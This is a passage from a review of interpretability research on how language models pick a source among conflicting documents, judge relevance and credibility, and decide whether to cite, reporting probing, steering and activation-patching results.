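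The signal is clear only around the answer tokens and much weaker at the end of the prompt, so it could be a by-product of the words the model is writing. Steering gives some evidence against that. On 200 held-out prompts, the model followed the second document 51.5% of the time without intervention. Pushing the activations towards "second document" raised this to 74.7%, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 32.2%. Pushing them in random directions left it between 51.0% and 52.3%.

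The direction therefore influences which document supplies the answer, although the preference probably starts elsewhere. In a sample of 30 questions, provisional predictions read from each layer showed a preference for one answer at a median of layer 4.5. The neurons that feed the direction diverged later, at about layer 11.

The result was weaker in a second model, Gemma 3 1B. A similar direction separated the answers with an AUC of 0.98, but steering along it changed the chosen document in only 28 of 960 runs, compared with 2 for a random direction. All but one of the 28 changes went the predicted way, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is far too small to show that this direction normally determines which document Gemma chooses.

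Assefa and Cho also studied whether the model tells the user that the documents disagree. Even when instructed to point out any conflict, Qwen did so in only 35% of 1,500 answers. The signal that best predicted whether it would mention the conflict appeared at layer 17, just before the response began, and reached an AUC of only 0.77.

They then steered the model towards disclosure on 109 prompts where it had ignored the instruction, and it acknowledged the conflict on up to 29 of them. Adding a second direction, which discouraged the model from settling on one side, raised that number to 46.

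Assefa and Cho conclude from the differences in layer, timing and strength that choosing a source and disclosing a conflict are separate internal states. A stricter test would steer each one and check whether the other stays the same. But the results show that when a one-sided answer leaves out a conflict, the activations can still reveal which document the model followed.

### Does the choice depend on these signals?

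Steering can push activations to values that a model would never reach by itself, so a successful push does not show that the model normally uses the direction. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, dealt with this by exchanging values that occur naturally. Their prompts contained a false claim, such as that grass is purple, worded either as definite or as an unverified rumour. Models followed the definite version more often. Using only prompts in which the claim was true, they found a direction $s$ that separated the two wordings. They then gave each false prompt its partner's value along that direction:

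$$h' = h + (z_{\text{partner}} - z)\,s, \qquad z = s \cdot h$$

Swapping the two wordings' values along the direction at eight layers closed 68% of the gap in behaviour in Qwen2.5-7B, 56% in Llama-3.1-8B and 30% in OLMo-2-7B. Random directions closed almost none of it. On this measure, 100% means that the two wordings have the same effect, and 200% means that their effects have swapped. The direction therefore accounts for a real but limited part of the choice between context and memory.

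Shih and colleagues also found that a direction taken from facts about US states separated the two wordings almost perfectly when applied to facts about countries, and vice versa, with AUCs of at least 0.995. But exchanging values along that direction at any single layer barely changed which source the model followed. Exchanging them at several layers might have had more effect.

Other work has found directions that control whether a model answers from the prompt or from memory. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) trained a model to follow either its context or its prior knowledge as instructed, and found a one-dimensional subspace in a single layer that controlled which one it followed. The same subspace worked in versions of the model without that training. Afendulev and colleagues applied their directions while the model was answering, and the directions also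 changed which source supplied the answer, though less reliably than they changed the model's later report of its source.

The choice between prompt and memory seems to form in the middle and later layers. The AttriWiki probe at the first answer token gave most weight to layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B. Zhao and colleagues could best predict the answer's source at the same depth in the closely related Llama3-8B.

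Researchers have had less success in linking each source to particular attention heads. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) identified "memory heads" and "context heads" in GPT-2 XL, but *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) found that such roles can reverse. Switching off any one of four influential heads in Gemma-2b made the context's answer more likely when a single sentence contradicted the model's memory. Switching off two of the four had the opposite effect when the contradiction came from a coherent paragraph.

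A state that selects a source also carries information about which source the model used. But it tracks the source only if it persists and affects something later, such as a citation or a source report. Harding's third criterion, that the state could misrepresent the source, is also still untested here, although the edits by Abbas and colleagues could identify the remembered answers needed to test it.

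## Does a model represent whether a document is relevant?

A model that answers from one document among several needs a way to identify which one is relevant to the question. Researchers in information retrieval, the field behind search engines, have worked on this problem for decades and define relevance more exactly than people do in everyday speech.

### What counts as relevant

Human assessors for the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running evaluation of search systems, grade passages on a four-point scale. Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025) gave the same scale to nine language models in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*. A passage gets a 3 if it is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer, a 2 if it has some answer that is unclear or buried, a 1 if it seems related but doesn't answer the query, and a 0 if it has nothing to do with the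 query. TREC's yes-or-no version counts only grades 2 and 3 as relevant, so a passage that only shares the query's topic doesn't count. The page on Kampala's nightlife would get a 1 for the question about Uganda's capital.

Sharing words with a query is not enough to make a document relevant either. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes two sentences written for the query "do goldfish grow". One says that these orange cyprinids continue to increase in size throughout their lives, which answers the query without using "goldfish" or "grow". The other presents the two words together as an example of word grouping and does not answer the query.

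Even so, shared words are a useful clue, and a standard search formula called BM25 relies on them entirely:

$$\text{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\mathrm{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f_t\,(k+1)}{f_t+k\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{L}\right)}$$

Here $f_t$ is the number of times the query word $t$ appears in document $d$, $|d|$ is its length, $L$ is the average document length, and $k$ and $b$ are constants. IDF, or inverse document frequency, is high for rare words. Each repetition of a word adds less to the score than the one before, and longer documents score lower for the same word counts. If a model's activations separate relevant from irrelevant documents, the activations may simply contain a score of this kind.

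Language models' relevance judgements may partly reflect how many words a passage shares with the query. Alaofi and colleagues found that passages GPT-4 wrongly called relevant contained 80% of the query's words on average, against 69% for passages it rightly rejected. Inserting query words into unrelated passages also swayed the models' labels, although *Illusions of Relevance* (2025) found that this had little effect on two other models. Yu and colleagues gave four small open models yes-or-no relevance tests and found that the models said yes where the human label was no in 19% to 45% of cases. On average, the models gave their labels over 95% probability whether they were right or wrong.

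### Patching a relevance judgement

Liu, Mao and Wen (2025), in *How do Large Language Models Understand Relevance?*, used activation patching to trace how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reaches such a judgement. They took 100 queries from MS MARCO, a collection of search queries and passages. Each query came with one passage that people had marked as relevant and one non-relevant passage from BM25's top 100 results. In one version of the task, the model had to say whether a passage answers the query. In the other, it had to say whether the first of two passages is more relevant than the second. They then copied activations from the run where the right answer was "yes" into the run where it was "no". They scored each patch as van Dort and Heuss did, where 1 means that the patch fully restored the preference for "yes".

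In the early layers, patches worked best at the document's tokens, with a score of 0.64 for the first feed-forward network in the two-document version. In the middle layers, patches at the query and the instruction mattered more. Around layer 15, the information reached the last token of the prompt, where patching the attention output scored 0.35 in the one-document version. After that layer, patches at earlier tokens had almost no effect. Two heads stood out at the last token, one in layer 15 and one in layer 31. The layer 31 head's output corresponded most strongly to the word "yes" or "no".

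Liu and colleagues describe this as extracting information, processing it under the instruction, and writing the judgement. The first and last steps would probably look much the same for any yes-or-no question about a document. Copying in the first layer's output from another document at every document token is nearly the same as giving the model that document as input, so the answer should change. A head that writes "yes" would be just as useful for answering whether the document is in English.

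A few heads in layers 8 and 10, through which the query's tokens attend to the document's, are the better candidates for a relevance signal. Patching only these attention weights had effects that correlated with those of patching the heads' whole output, at 0.65 for one document and 0.82 for two, so at least part of their contribution comes from comparing the query with the document. But even the strongest head scored only about 0.1 on its own.

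To test whether the model needs the heads they had found, the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with averages. The first column of scores below is F1 for judging single documents, where 0.5 is chance. The second is nDCG@10, which measures how well a system orders its top ten results, where 1 is the best possible score.

| Heads replaced | Judging relevance (F1) | Reordering search results (nDCG@10) |
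|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| 80 at random | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| 20 strongest at the document | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 20 strongest at the query | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| 20 strongest at the instruction | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| 20 strongest at the last token | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| All four groups | 0.47 | 0.51 |

Replacing all four groups of heads, less than a tenth of the model's 1,024, reduced its relevance judgments to chance and its reordering of documents to the quality of the original BM25 list. Most of the damage to the judgments came from replacing heads at the last token, some of which may be needed for any "yes" or "no" answer. The drop from 0.91 to 0.81 is more specific to relevance, because it came from replacing heads that act at the query. Liu and colleagues suggest that other heads hold backup copies of the same information, which would explain why the drop was not larger.

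The patching results looked similar on a second dataset, Natural Questions, and in Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They show that these models use a comparison between query and document, but that comparison could still be based largely on shared words. The non-relevant passages shared words with the queries, since BM25 had retrieved them, but the researchers did not match the amount of overlap within each pair.

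### Reading relevance in seven languages

A probe can test more directly whether the activations separate relevant from non-relevant documents. Bernardelle, Mohtadi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal*, trained linear probes on six models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. They asked each model to judge relevance and read its activation at the last token of the prompt, just before it answered. Their English test used 54 TREC queries with 11,386 graded passages, and they always tested a probe on queries it had not seen. They measured agreement with the human assessors by Cohen's kappa,

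$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance.

The probes did poorly in early layers and best in middle to late ones. When grades 1 to 3 counted as relevant, $\kappa$ was between 0.33 and 0.38. When only grades 2 and 3 counted, so that the probe had to distinguish a passage containing an answer from a merely related one, $\kappa$ fell to between 0.24 and 0.32. These scores are modest, but the models' own answers were often no better. On the looser definition, Llama-3.1-8B's answers scored 0.19 and its probe 0.35, while Qwen2.5-7B's answers scored 0.38 and its probe 0.35.

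Bernardelle and colleagues take this as a sign that some models hold information about relevance that doesn't show in their answers. Part of the gap may be miscalibration, though. Aya-Expanse-8B gave the top grade to 37% of passages, while people gave it to 5.7%. The probe learned from human labels how rare relevant passages are, and the model received no such training. On the stricter definition, the answers of all three Qwen models beat the probes.

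The multilingual test used queries and Wikipedia passages in English, Chinese, French, Arabic, Japanese, Swahili and Telugu. Probes trained in one language and tested in another did worse than probes trained and tested in the same language, but they still recovered some of the signal. This transfer makes it unlikely that the probes had merely learned which words tend to appear in relevant passages, because a probe that had learned only English words would be of little use in Telugu.

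Transfer across languages does not rule out word overlap. Each Telugu query came with a Telugu passage, and a signal meaning "the document repeats the query's words" could work in any language. Bernardelle and colleagues argue that surface overlap would have produced the best transfer in early layers. But they read activations at the last token, and when Liu and colleagues patched the same Llama model, information from the document had little effect at that token before about layer 15. An overlap signal would therefore also appear late. Pairing a query in one language with a document in another would be a stricter test, because the two would share hardly any words.

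### Soft word matching and beyond

Models trained to rank documents contain detailed information about word overlap between query and document. Chowdhury, Nijasure and Allan (2024), in *Probing Ranking LLMs*, probed four such models, with roughly 7 to 13 billion parameters, for 19 features that engineers had designed for older search systems. They scored each probe by $R^2$, the share of the variation in a feature that the probe explains. For the number and proportion of query words that appear in the document, the best scores were 0.95 to 0.98. They found no sign of the BM25 score, or of several features based on total or maximum word counts.

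Chowdhury and colleagues partially checked whether the models use this information by using gradients to estimate how much individual neurons contributed to the ranking. In RankLlama-7B, the groups of neurons that tracked the well-predicted features were in the 95th percentile for contribution in 79 of 100 cases. Gradients approximate the effect of an intervention.

In *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025) intervened in a 12-layer model that reads a query and a document together and outputs a single relevance score. In the first nine layers, attention heads called "matching heads" attend strongly from query words to the same words in the document, and more weakly to words with similar meanings. Heads in a later layer combine these matches, giving more weight to rare words. The same four late heads carried the effect on the score whether the researchers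 added an exact match to the document or a related word, such as "Toronto" for the query word "Quebec".

When the researchers replaced the matching heads' outputs with averages, the mean score of documents with an added query word fell from 5.1 to −4.4. They also found one component of the model's word vectors that tracks how rare each word is. Editing it to make "computer" count as rarer generally raised the score of a document consisting of that word repeated. A simple formula built from the matching heads and the rarity component had a correlation of 0.84 with the model's scores, compared with 0.46 for ordinary BM25.

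This is the clearest causal evidence for any relevance signal, and it shows a soft form of word matching. Such matching could connect "goldfish" with "cyprinids", but it would also give a high score to a passage full of related words that never answers the query. The model is much smaller than a chatbot and has only one task, so larger models may well do more than match words.

There is some evidence that models represent whether a document is relevant. *Where Relevance Emerges* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) ranked documents by the model's attention instead of asking it for a judgement. Each document's score was the total attention from the query's tokens to the document's tokens, minus the attention the document received when the query was just "N/A". In all five models tested, the middle layers gave the best rankings. On BRIGHT, a benchmark where finding the right document takes reasoning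 and matching keywords helps little, the keyword-based method BM25 scored 0.137 on nDCG@10. Attention from all layers of Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.175, and the best single layer scored 0.209, although the researchers picked that layer using the test data. Three of the five models did worse than BM25 using all layers but better than it using only their best layer.

Exact word overlap cannot explain Llama's advantage over BM25, though soft matching might account for part of it. Chen and colleagues measured the model's attention without altering it, so their results do not show how much attention affects the model's answers. There may also be no single relevance mechanism. *Re$^3$Rank* (2026) ranks documents with a small, fixed set of heads, but *Learning to Route Queries to Heads for Attention-based Re-ranking* (2026) notes that the useful heads can differ from query to query.

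Sentences like Yu and colleagues' would allow a sharper test. A researcher could take activations from a passage that answers the query in different words and patch them into the model's run on a passage that repeats the query's words without answering it. If patching the heads that Liu and colleagues found at the query changed the model's judgement to "yes", those heads would be carrying information beyond word overlap.

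### Choosing among papers that all fit

In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how models choose which papers to cite when they can't cite every relevant one. They collected 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a family of methods for training one model to imitate another. In each prompt, they showed a model 30 of these papers at random and asked for a short review or position piece that cited at most 10. They kept the real titles and abstracts but invented the authors, reassigned the years, and hid the journals and citation counts, which removed the usual signs of prestige. Because every candidate was in the prompt, models could choose papers they couldn't recall from memory.

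Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each answered 120 prompts. In their answers, the 12 most-cited papers received 23.3% to 30.2% of all citations, compared with 15.6% when the same number of papers was picked at random from the same panels. Each model left between 2 and 20 papers uncited, although every paper appeared in about 30 panels. The models largely favoured the same papers, with an average correlation of 0.65 between two models' preferences.

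Eight experts completed 53 of the same prompts. The 12 papers they cited most received 18.9% of their citations, almost the same as the 18.7% expected by chance on those prompts, while the models' shares ranged from 24.5% to 31.9%. The experts only selected papers and did not write reviews, but the models' preferences remained when they too only selected papers. The human comparison is limited because one expert completed 41 of the 53 prompts. Alemohammad and colleagues estimate that the experts could have had a stable preference up to 7.5% as strong as the average model's without the study detecting it.

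The models' preference depends on the text of titles and abstracts. When the researchers moved titles and abstracts to different records, GPT-5 mini's citations moved with them. Its preferences also barely changed when other models rewrote every abstract. They correlated at 0.96 to 1.00 with the original preferences for the four rewrites that best kept the meaning while changing the wording. Shared phrases therefore cannot explain the result, but single words might. The researchers required each rewrite to preserve the paper's score on a keyword index that measures how central a paper is to distillation methods, so many technical terms probably survived. That index correlated at 0.54 with the models' shared preference and at only 0.26 with the experts' choices.

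It is hard to say whether this preference reflects a sense of relevance, because every prompt concerned the same topic. The models favoured papers on the core methods of knowledge distillation, and a review of that topic could reasonably favour them over a paper that applies it to 3D object detection. If that explains the preference, the models were ranking papers by relevance more consistently than the experts were.

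Other results suggest a bias towards certain content. Without the limit of ten, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and showed no detectable preference, so they seem to have considered nearly all of them fit to cite. About 5% of the variation in GPT-5 mini's preferences came from the invented details, mostly the authors' surnames, which have nothing to do with relevance. The models also agreed less when the candidate papers were written by models. After correcting for noise, the correlation between their citation rates was 0.68 for real papers and 0.20 for generated ones. A general sense of relevance should carry over to new papers on the same topic, unless those papers are all roughly equally relevant.

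Changing the question would help separate the two explanations. If the prompt asked for a review of distillation in 3D object detection, a model that ranks by relevance should start to favour the paper it had avoided, while a model with a fixed preference for core methods would still rank that paper near the bottom. Finding an internal state behind the preference would require repeating the experiment on open models, because all eleven models in the study are commercial systems and outside researchers cannot inspect their activations.

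## Does a model represent how reliable a source is?

A relevant document can still be wrong, so a model also needs some way to judge how far to trust it. A reader can check who is speaking and whether what they say is consistent. A post that says "three of the five towns, or 80%" contains an arithmetic mistake that a reader can spot without knowing anything about the author.

### Impossible statistics in a message thread

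In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested whether models detect when a source's figures are inconsistent with each other. They wrote workplace message threads in which four sources disagree about a number, and asked models for a single best estimate. In the venture-capital version, an investment team wants to know what share of its customers a company keeps. A senior partner offers a hunch, a colleague passes on figures from a bank and from one of the company's customers, and an analyst reports a calculation. The other two versions concern the return on an advertising campaign and the prevalence of a disease in a county. The main comparison covered six models: three Claude models, GPT-5.4, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B.

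The analyst's message came in six forms. One was a bare number. Two described a sound method, one with valid statistics and one without, and another described the same method with impossible statistics. The last two used jargon that did not suit the task, one with statistics and one without.

In the venture-capital version, the impossible statistic was a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03% from a sample of 2,400 accounts. The standard error for a sample of that size is

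$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{2400}} \approx 0.009$$

so the interval should run from about 73.3% to 76.7%. The marketing analyst reported a p-value of 0.00003 from an experiment on 14 regions. Those regions can be split into two groups of seven in only 3,432 ways, so the p-value cannot be lower than about 0.0003. The public-health analyst reported a correlation of 0.97 between data sources too noisy to correlate above about 0.75.

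To measure how far an estimate followed the analyst, Pradhan and Goley used a Source Preference Index:

$$\text{SPI} = \frac{\text{estimate} - \text{consensus}}{\text{focal value} - \text{consensus}}$$

The focal value is the analyst's number, and the consensus is the average of the other sources. Suppose the others average 82% and the analyst says 49%. A model that answers 55% scores (55 − 82) / (49 − 82), or about 0.82, because its answer is most of the way from the consensus to the analyst's number. A score of 0 means the model gave the consensus as its answer.

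When the analyst disagreed with all three other sources, a bare number or unsuitable jargon had little influence. A sound method with valid statistics raised the index by 0.24 to 0.67 over a bare number, depending on the model. Impossible statistics raised it almost as much. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.68 with valid statistics and 0.67 with impossible ones, and GPT-5.4, which had the largest gap, scored 0.58 and 0.48. Disclosing a conflict of interest moved the index by only 0.018 on average.

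The models could often catch the same errors when they saw only the analyst's claim and were told to review it. They criticised every claim, including the valid ones, so Pradhan and Goley counted only reviews that named the actual flaw. By that measure, the models caught the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. Five of the six caught the impossible correlation at least 75% of the time, while GPT-5.4 caught it 20% of the time. No model caught the marketing p-value more than 23% of the time.

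The three versions gave very different results, which pooling obscures. The table shows Claude Opus 4.5's detection rate and how much of the four sources' total influence on its estimates came from the analyst. Equal weighting would give the analyst 25%.

| Version | Flaw named in isolation | Share with method only | Share with valid statistics | Share with impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
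| Venture capital | 100% | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Marketing | 15% | 66% | 77% | 80% |
| Public health | 96% | 74% | 75% | 84% |

In the venture-capital thread, the analyst had no more influence with the impossible interval than with the method description and no statistics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 showed the same pattern, so three of the models discounted the most obvious fabrication. In marketing, the models mostly couldn't recognise the flaw. Public health is the clearest case of a model not using an ability it has. Opus nearly always caught the impossible correlation in isolation, but it gave the analyst more weight with that correlation than with a valid one.

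Models often followed the analyst even when they identified a problem in the thread. In one venture-capital trial, Sonnet's reasoning described an interval of 48.97% to 49.03% as suspicious, but Sonnet still gave the analyst significant weight and estimated 52% to 55%, when the consensus was about 82%.

Unlike the thread, the isolated test included no other sources and asked for a review instead of an estimate. Pradhan and Goley partly separated the effects of these two changes by adding a checklist of statistical tests to the thread's instructions. In Opus, the checklist lowered the index by 0.39 for impossible statistics and 0.18 for valid ones. In GPT-5.4, it lowered the index by 0.22 and 0.04. In Qwen and OLMo, trust went up for both kinds of statistics. Opus and GPT-5.4 became more selective, since their index fell further for impossible statistics, although Pradhan and Goley describe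 the overall result as blanket scepticism. Part of these two models' failure therefore seems to come from not being asked to check the statistics.

### What the activations contain

Pradhan and Goley trained probes on activations from Qwen and OLMo at the last token of the prompt. They trained one to distinguish sound methods from unsuitable jargon, and another to distinguish valid from impossible statistics. Each probe was trained on one subject, such as marketing, and tested on another. At layer 8, the methodology probe reached an average AUC of 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo. The statistics probe scored 0.52 and 0.56, close to chance.

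The methodology result held up against several simpler explanations. Jargon-filled descriptions from different subjects shared at most 17% of their words. Removing the direction that tracked prompt length lowered OLMo's score only to 0.79, and a classifier that counted technical terms usually failed to transfer. The probe may be detecting whether a method suits the task rather than just an academic tone.

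The result for numerical validity is harder to interpret because the average transfer scores count a probe that is consistently wrong as a success. When the models saw each claim alone, these averages were 0.87 and 0.88, but a probe trained on public health ranked every pair from the other two subjects the wrong way round. So even in isolation, the models had no single direction that represented "these numbers are valid". The information was still present in the thread, where a probe trained and tested on venture capital alone reached 0.995 in OLMo, though that probe may have detected only the unusual digits in the interval.

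Pradhan and Goley used causal tracing, a relative of activation patching, to find which parts of the prompt affected the estimate. They added noise to the tokens in which the analyst presents the method and results, then restored the original activations one layer at a time and measured how much of the original estimate came back. Restoring the analyst's tokens recovered much of it in Qwen's lower layers, but after a transition at about layers 46 to 52 of 64, only restoring the last token did. Recovery by layer was nearly identical for valid and impossible statistics.

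The analyst's description mattered much less when most of the other sources agreed with the analyst. This is partly to be expected, since there was then little disagreement for the description to settle. Pradhan and Goley also measured how strongly each component of Qwen pushed the output towards the analyst's number. Together, the components pushed towards it when the method was sound and away from it when the jargon was unsuitable, but their combined push hardly changed when impossible statistics replaced valid ones.

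These experiments show that the analyst's description affects the estimate, and that the activations encode what kind of method it describes. They don't quite show that the model uses the direction the probe found, because the noise destroyed all the information in those tokens. Steering along that direction would be a more direct test. The tracing also left out the model's written reasoning, although the models were just as insensitive to impossible statistics with reasoning switched off.

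### Who is speaking

The causal evidence is stronger for a signal about the speaker's identity. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) tested vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They made screenshots of news articles, changed only the newspaper's name at the top, and asked, "Is this a credible, trustworthy news source?" They scored each answer by the model's log-odds of "Yes" over "No". In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the score ranged from +6.32 for *The New York Times* (odds of about 550 to 1 for "Yes") to −4.59 for the *National Enquirer* (about 100 to 1 for "No"). The order of the eight outlets largely matched professional ratings. Logos without readable names produced a similar order.

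A probe sorted outlets into high and low credibility perfectly at every layer, even the first, because it could rely on their names. Liao and Cao therefore trained a probe to predict the credibility score itself and tested it on outlets left out of its training. It did best at layer 19 of 28. They also copied the last token's activation from a *Daily Mail* run into a *National Enquirer* run. Copying it before layer 19 had almost no effect, but at later layers the answer increasingly followed the copied activation. They found the same relative depth in a second model, InternVL3-8B.

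Liao and Cao conclude that the credibility judgement forms at layers 19 to 21, but they patched only the last token. The judgement could form earlier, at the tokens for the newspaper's name, and reach the last token in those layers, much like the relevance signal that Liu and colleagues traced.

Some component features of the layer 20 activations tracked credibility. Adding a low-credibility feature to runs with *The New York Times* lowered the score by 3.63, and adding a high-credibility feature to runs with the *National Enquirer* raised it by 1.62. Steering also moved the scores of seven outlets that were not used to find the direction, at 61% of the original strength. The model therefore has a fairly general signal for an outlet's credibility, and changing that signal changes its answer.

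The outlet can affect a model's rating of an article more than the content does. Liao and Cao wrote a well-sourced version of each story and a version with warning signs such as anonymous sources and sensational wording. Articles with warning signs scored +1.58 under trusted outlets, while well-sourced articles scored −1.00 under distrusted ones. Overall, the outlet had about 1.8 times as much effect as the content. The model could tell the versions apart, because when Liao and Cao asked it whether an article cited specific sources, its answer depended on the article and hardly at all on the outlet.

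Steering against the credibility signal cut the gap between trusted and distrusted outlets by 41% for articles with warning signs, and kept 75% of the model's sensitivity to content. A one-sentence instruction to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet cut the gap by 89%. The original gap may not have been a mistake, because the model was asked about the news source, and one poor article is limited evidence against a good newspaper. Liao and Cao regard most of the model's ranking as warranted, though it rates the *Daily Mail* too highly.

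Models also favour certain sources when choosing content. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested which of three articles about the same event models would choose, with one article each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Swapping the outlets' names changed which articles the models chose, and telling them not to favour any source made little difference. Some preferences suited the subject. For example, models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health but only 19% for papers on computer vision. Other preferences depended on superficial details, such as whether a source was identified by its name or its social-media handle. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when given its name but only 53% when given its handle.

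Models can select a worse item when it comes from a source they prefer. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models search the web for products, hotels and papers. They compared pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other, and counted the cases where the model selected only one of the two. The models selected the worse item 68% of the time (the median across models and tasks) when it came from a preferred site and the better one came from a disfavoured site, and 2% of the time when the sites were reversed. The items also differed in other ways, but the site's name had an effect by itself. When Song and colleagues swapped the names on pairs that met the same requirements, the same content did better under the preferred name in every model and task.

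They also showed how such a preference could arise. They trained three small models to choose the better of two products, and put an invented shop's name on the better product 80% of the time. Afterwards, when both products met the request equally well, the models chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time, up from about 50%. If a shop usually has the better product, its name is useful evidence when the descriptions leave something out. Consistent with that, adding a missing price to both products weakened existing preferences in all five models tested, by 3 to 28 percentage points.

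### Rating a source and acting on the rating

A model could misjudge a source's reliability, or it could judge it correctly and ignore the judgement. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these failures. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, told them that a named news outlet had given a different answer, and asked again. When two outlets make comparable claims about the same question, a model should move its answer further towards the claim from the more reliable outlet. The models did so only 51% to 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. Larger and newer models did no better. An outlet's popularity had a slightly larger effect than its reliability, though both effects were small.

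In another condition, the models had to rate the outlet's reliability before answering again. Their ratings correlated moderately with expert ratings (0.41). The size of their updates correlated with their own ratings at 0.46, but with the expert ratings at only 0.09. The models therefore estimated reliability imperfectly and only partly used their estimates. The 0.46 probably overstates how much a model normally uses its estimate, because here it had just written the rating into its context. Without that step, reliability had almost no effect on their updates.

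This near-absence of an effect is surprising given the strong preferences that Song and colleagues found. The difference in tasks may explain it. A model choosing between two items sees both sources together, and even a weak preference can decide a close choice. Ashkinaze and colleagues showed one outlet at a time and measured how far a number moved, and many of their outlets were obscure.

Models also distinguish between broader kinds of source, such as users and documents. In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave 27 models multiple-choice questions together with a claim from a user, a document or both. Documents had more influence than users in 39 of 54 combinations of model and dataset. The wording was the same for both, so the difference must come mainly from whether the claim was labelled as coming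 from a user or a document. But most models couldn't tell good claims from bad ones. They accepted a correct claim 78% to 90% of the time on average when their own answer was wrong, but kept a correct answer against a wrong claim only 31% to 41% of the time.

Models can use a source's track record to judge its reliability when the prompt shows that record, but they apply the judgment only to certain subjects. One experiment in Guan (2026), *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, used invented speakers so that reputation played no part. Two villagers predicted a river's level each week, and one was right in 18 of 20 weeks while the other was right in 10. All six models trusted the better forecaster's new predictions more, by 15.5 to 41.1 points on a 100-point scale. Five of them also gave more credence to that villager's natural explanations of other events, such as that goat pens caused a fever,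 but hardly any more to explanations involving spirits.

In another experiment, Guan attributed meaningless New Age statements to either a physicist or a spiritual leader. People found the physicist more credible, but most models favoured the spiritual leader. When Guan rewrote the statements in equally meaningless physics vocabulary, most models switched to the physicist. The models therefore seem to have responded to how well the speaker suited the words.

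### Credible or credible-sounding

The methodology signal in Pradhan and Goley's experiment could represent "this source is reliable" or "this reads like sound analysis". When a sound method comes with impossible statistics, the signal is wrong under the first interpretation but right under the second. The second fits better, because the signal and the model's estimate both depend on the kind of method described, while making the numbers impossible often has little effect. The signal for news outlets is closer to real reliability, since an outlet's reputation partly reflects its record. But it follows the name at the top of the page, which can be faked in a screenshot.

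This is good evidence that models represent how credible a source sounds and use that information. A representation of how credible the source actually is would also have to change with evidence, such as an error in the source's figures or a poor record. Guan's models did respond to a source's record, but Guan did not examine their activations, so it is unknown whether this response involves the same internal signals as the response to an outlet's reputation.

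One reply is that it is reasonable to judge a source by how it describes its methods, and Pradhan and Goley agree. The analyst is the only source in the thread who explains how the number was obtained. In published text, careful descriptions of methods usually accompany better results, and the reported statistics are almost always consistent. An impossible interval could also be a typing error in an otherwise good analysis. The thread has no true answer, so a high index shows that the analyst had influence but doesn't show that the estimate was wrong.

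The reply justifies giving the analyst more weight than a colleague's hunch, but not giving the analyst extra weight because of the impossible statistics, which is what happened in the public-health thread. A typing error might be forgivable, but it is no reason to trust the analysis more. Careful writing also usually indicates careful work, but not when someone imitates it on purpose. The valid and fabricated messages in the public-health thread differed only in two digits, with 0.71 changed to 0.97.

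## How does a model decide to cite a document it was given?

A model can take an answer from a document without citing it, or cite a document that had nothing to do with its answer. Van Dort and Heuss studied the point at which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct either opens a citation bracket or ends the sentence, and traced which parts of the model influence that choice.

### One question, two documents

They took short factual questions from the PopQA dataset and ran each one twice, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, as in the Uganda example. The irrelevant document was a sentence of the same form, such as one about another country's capital. In both prompts, they told the model to cite the document with "[1]" if it was relevant, to answer from its own knowledge without a citation if it was irrelevant, and never to cite information that did not come from the document.

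After "Kampala", the model could continue with a bracket or a full stop. It gives every possible next token a raw score called a logit, which softmax converts into a probability. Van Dort and Heuss subtracted the full stop's logit from the bracket's. A difference of 4 means that the bracket is about 55 times as likely as the full stop ($e^4 \approx 55$), and a negative difference means that the full stop is more likely. For the patching experiments, they kept only questions that had the same form and for which the two documents led the model to clearly opposite choices.

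Suppose the difference is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the irrelevant one, and that copying one activation from the first run into the second raises it from −2 to 1. The normalised patching score is then

$$\text{score} = \frac{1-(-2)}{4-(-2)} = \frac{3}{6} = 0.5$$

The patch closes half the gap between the two runs. It also changes what the model would write, because a difference of 1 makes the bracket nearly three times as likely as the full stop.

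### From a shared name to a bracket

The process starts with "Uganda", a name that appears in both the document and the question. In the first layer, the feed-forward network adds information to the activation at "Uganda" in the document, and this information then reaches "Uganda" in the question. The question has the same wording in both runs, so the activation at that word can differ only because of the document. Copying this activation from one run to the other could restore the citation or break it. Van Dort and Heuss interpret the activation as a flag that the document mentions Uganda.

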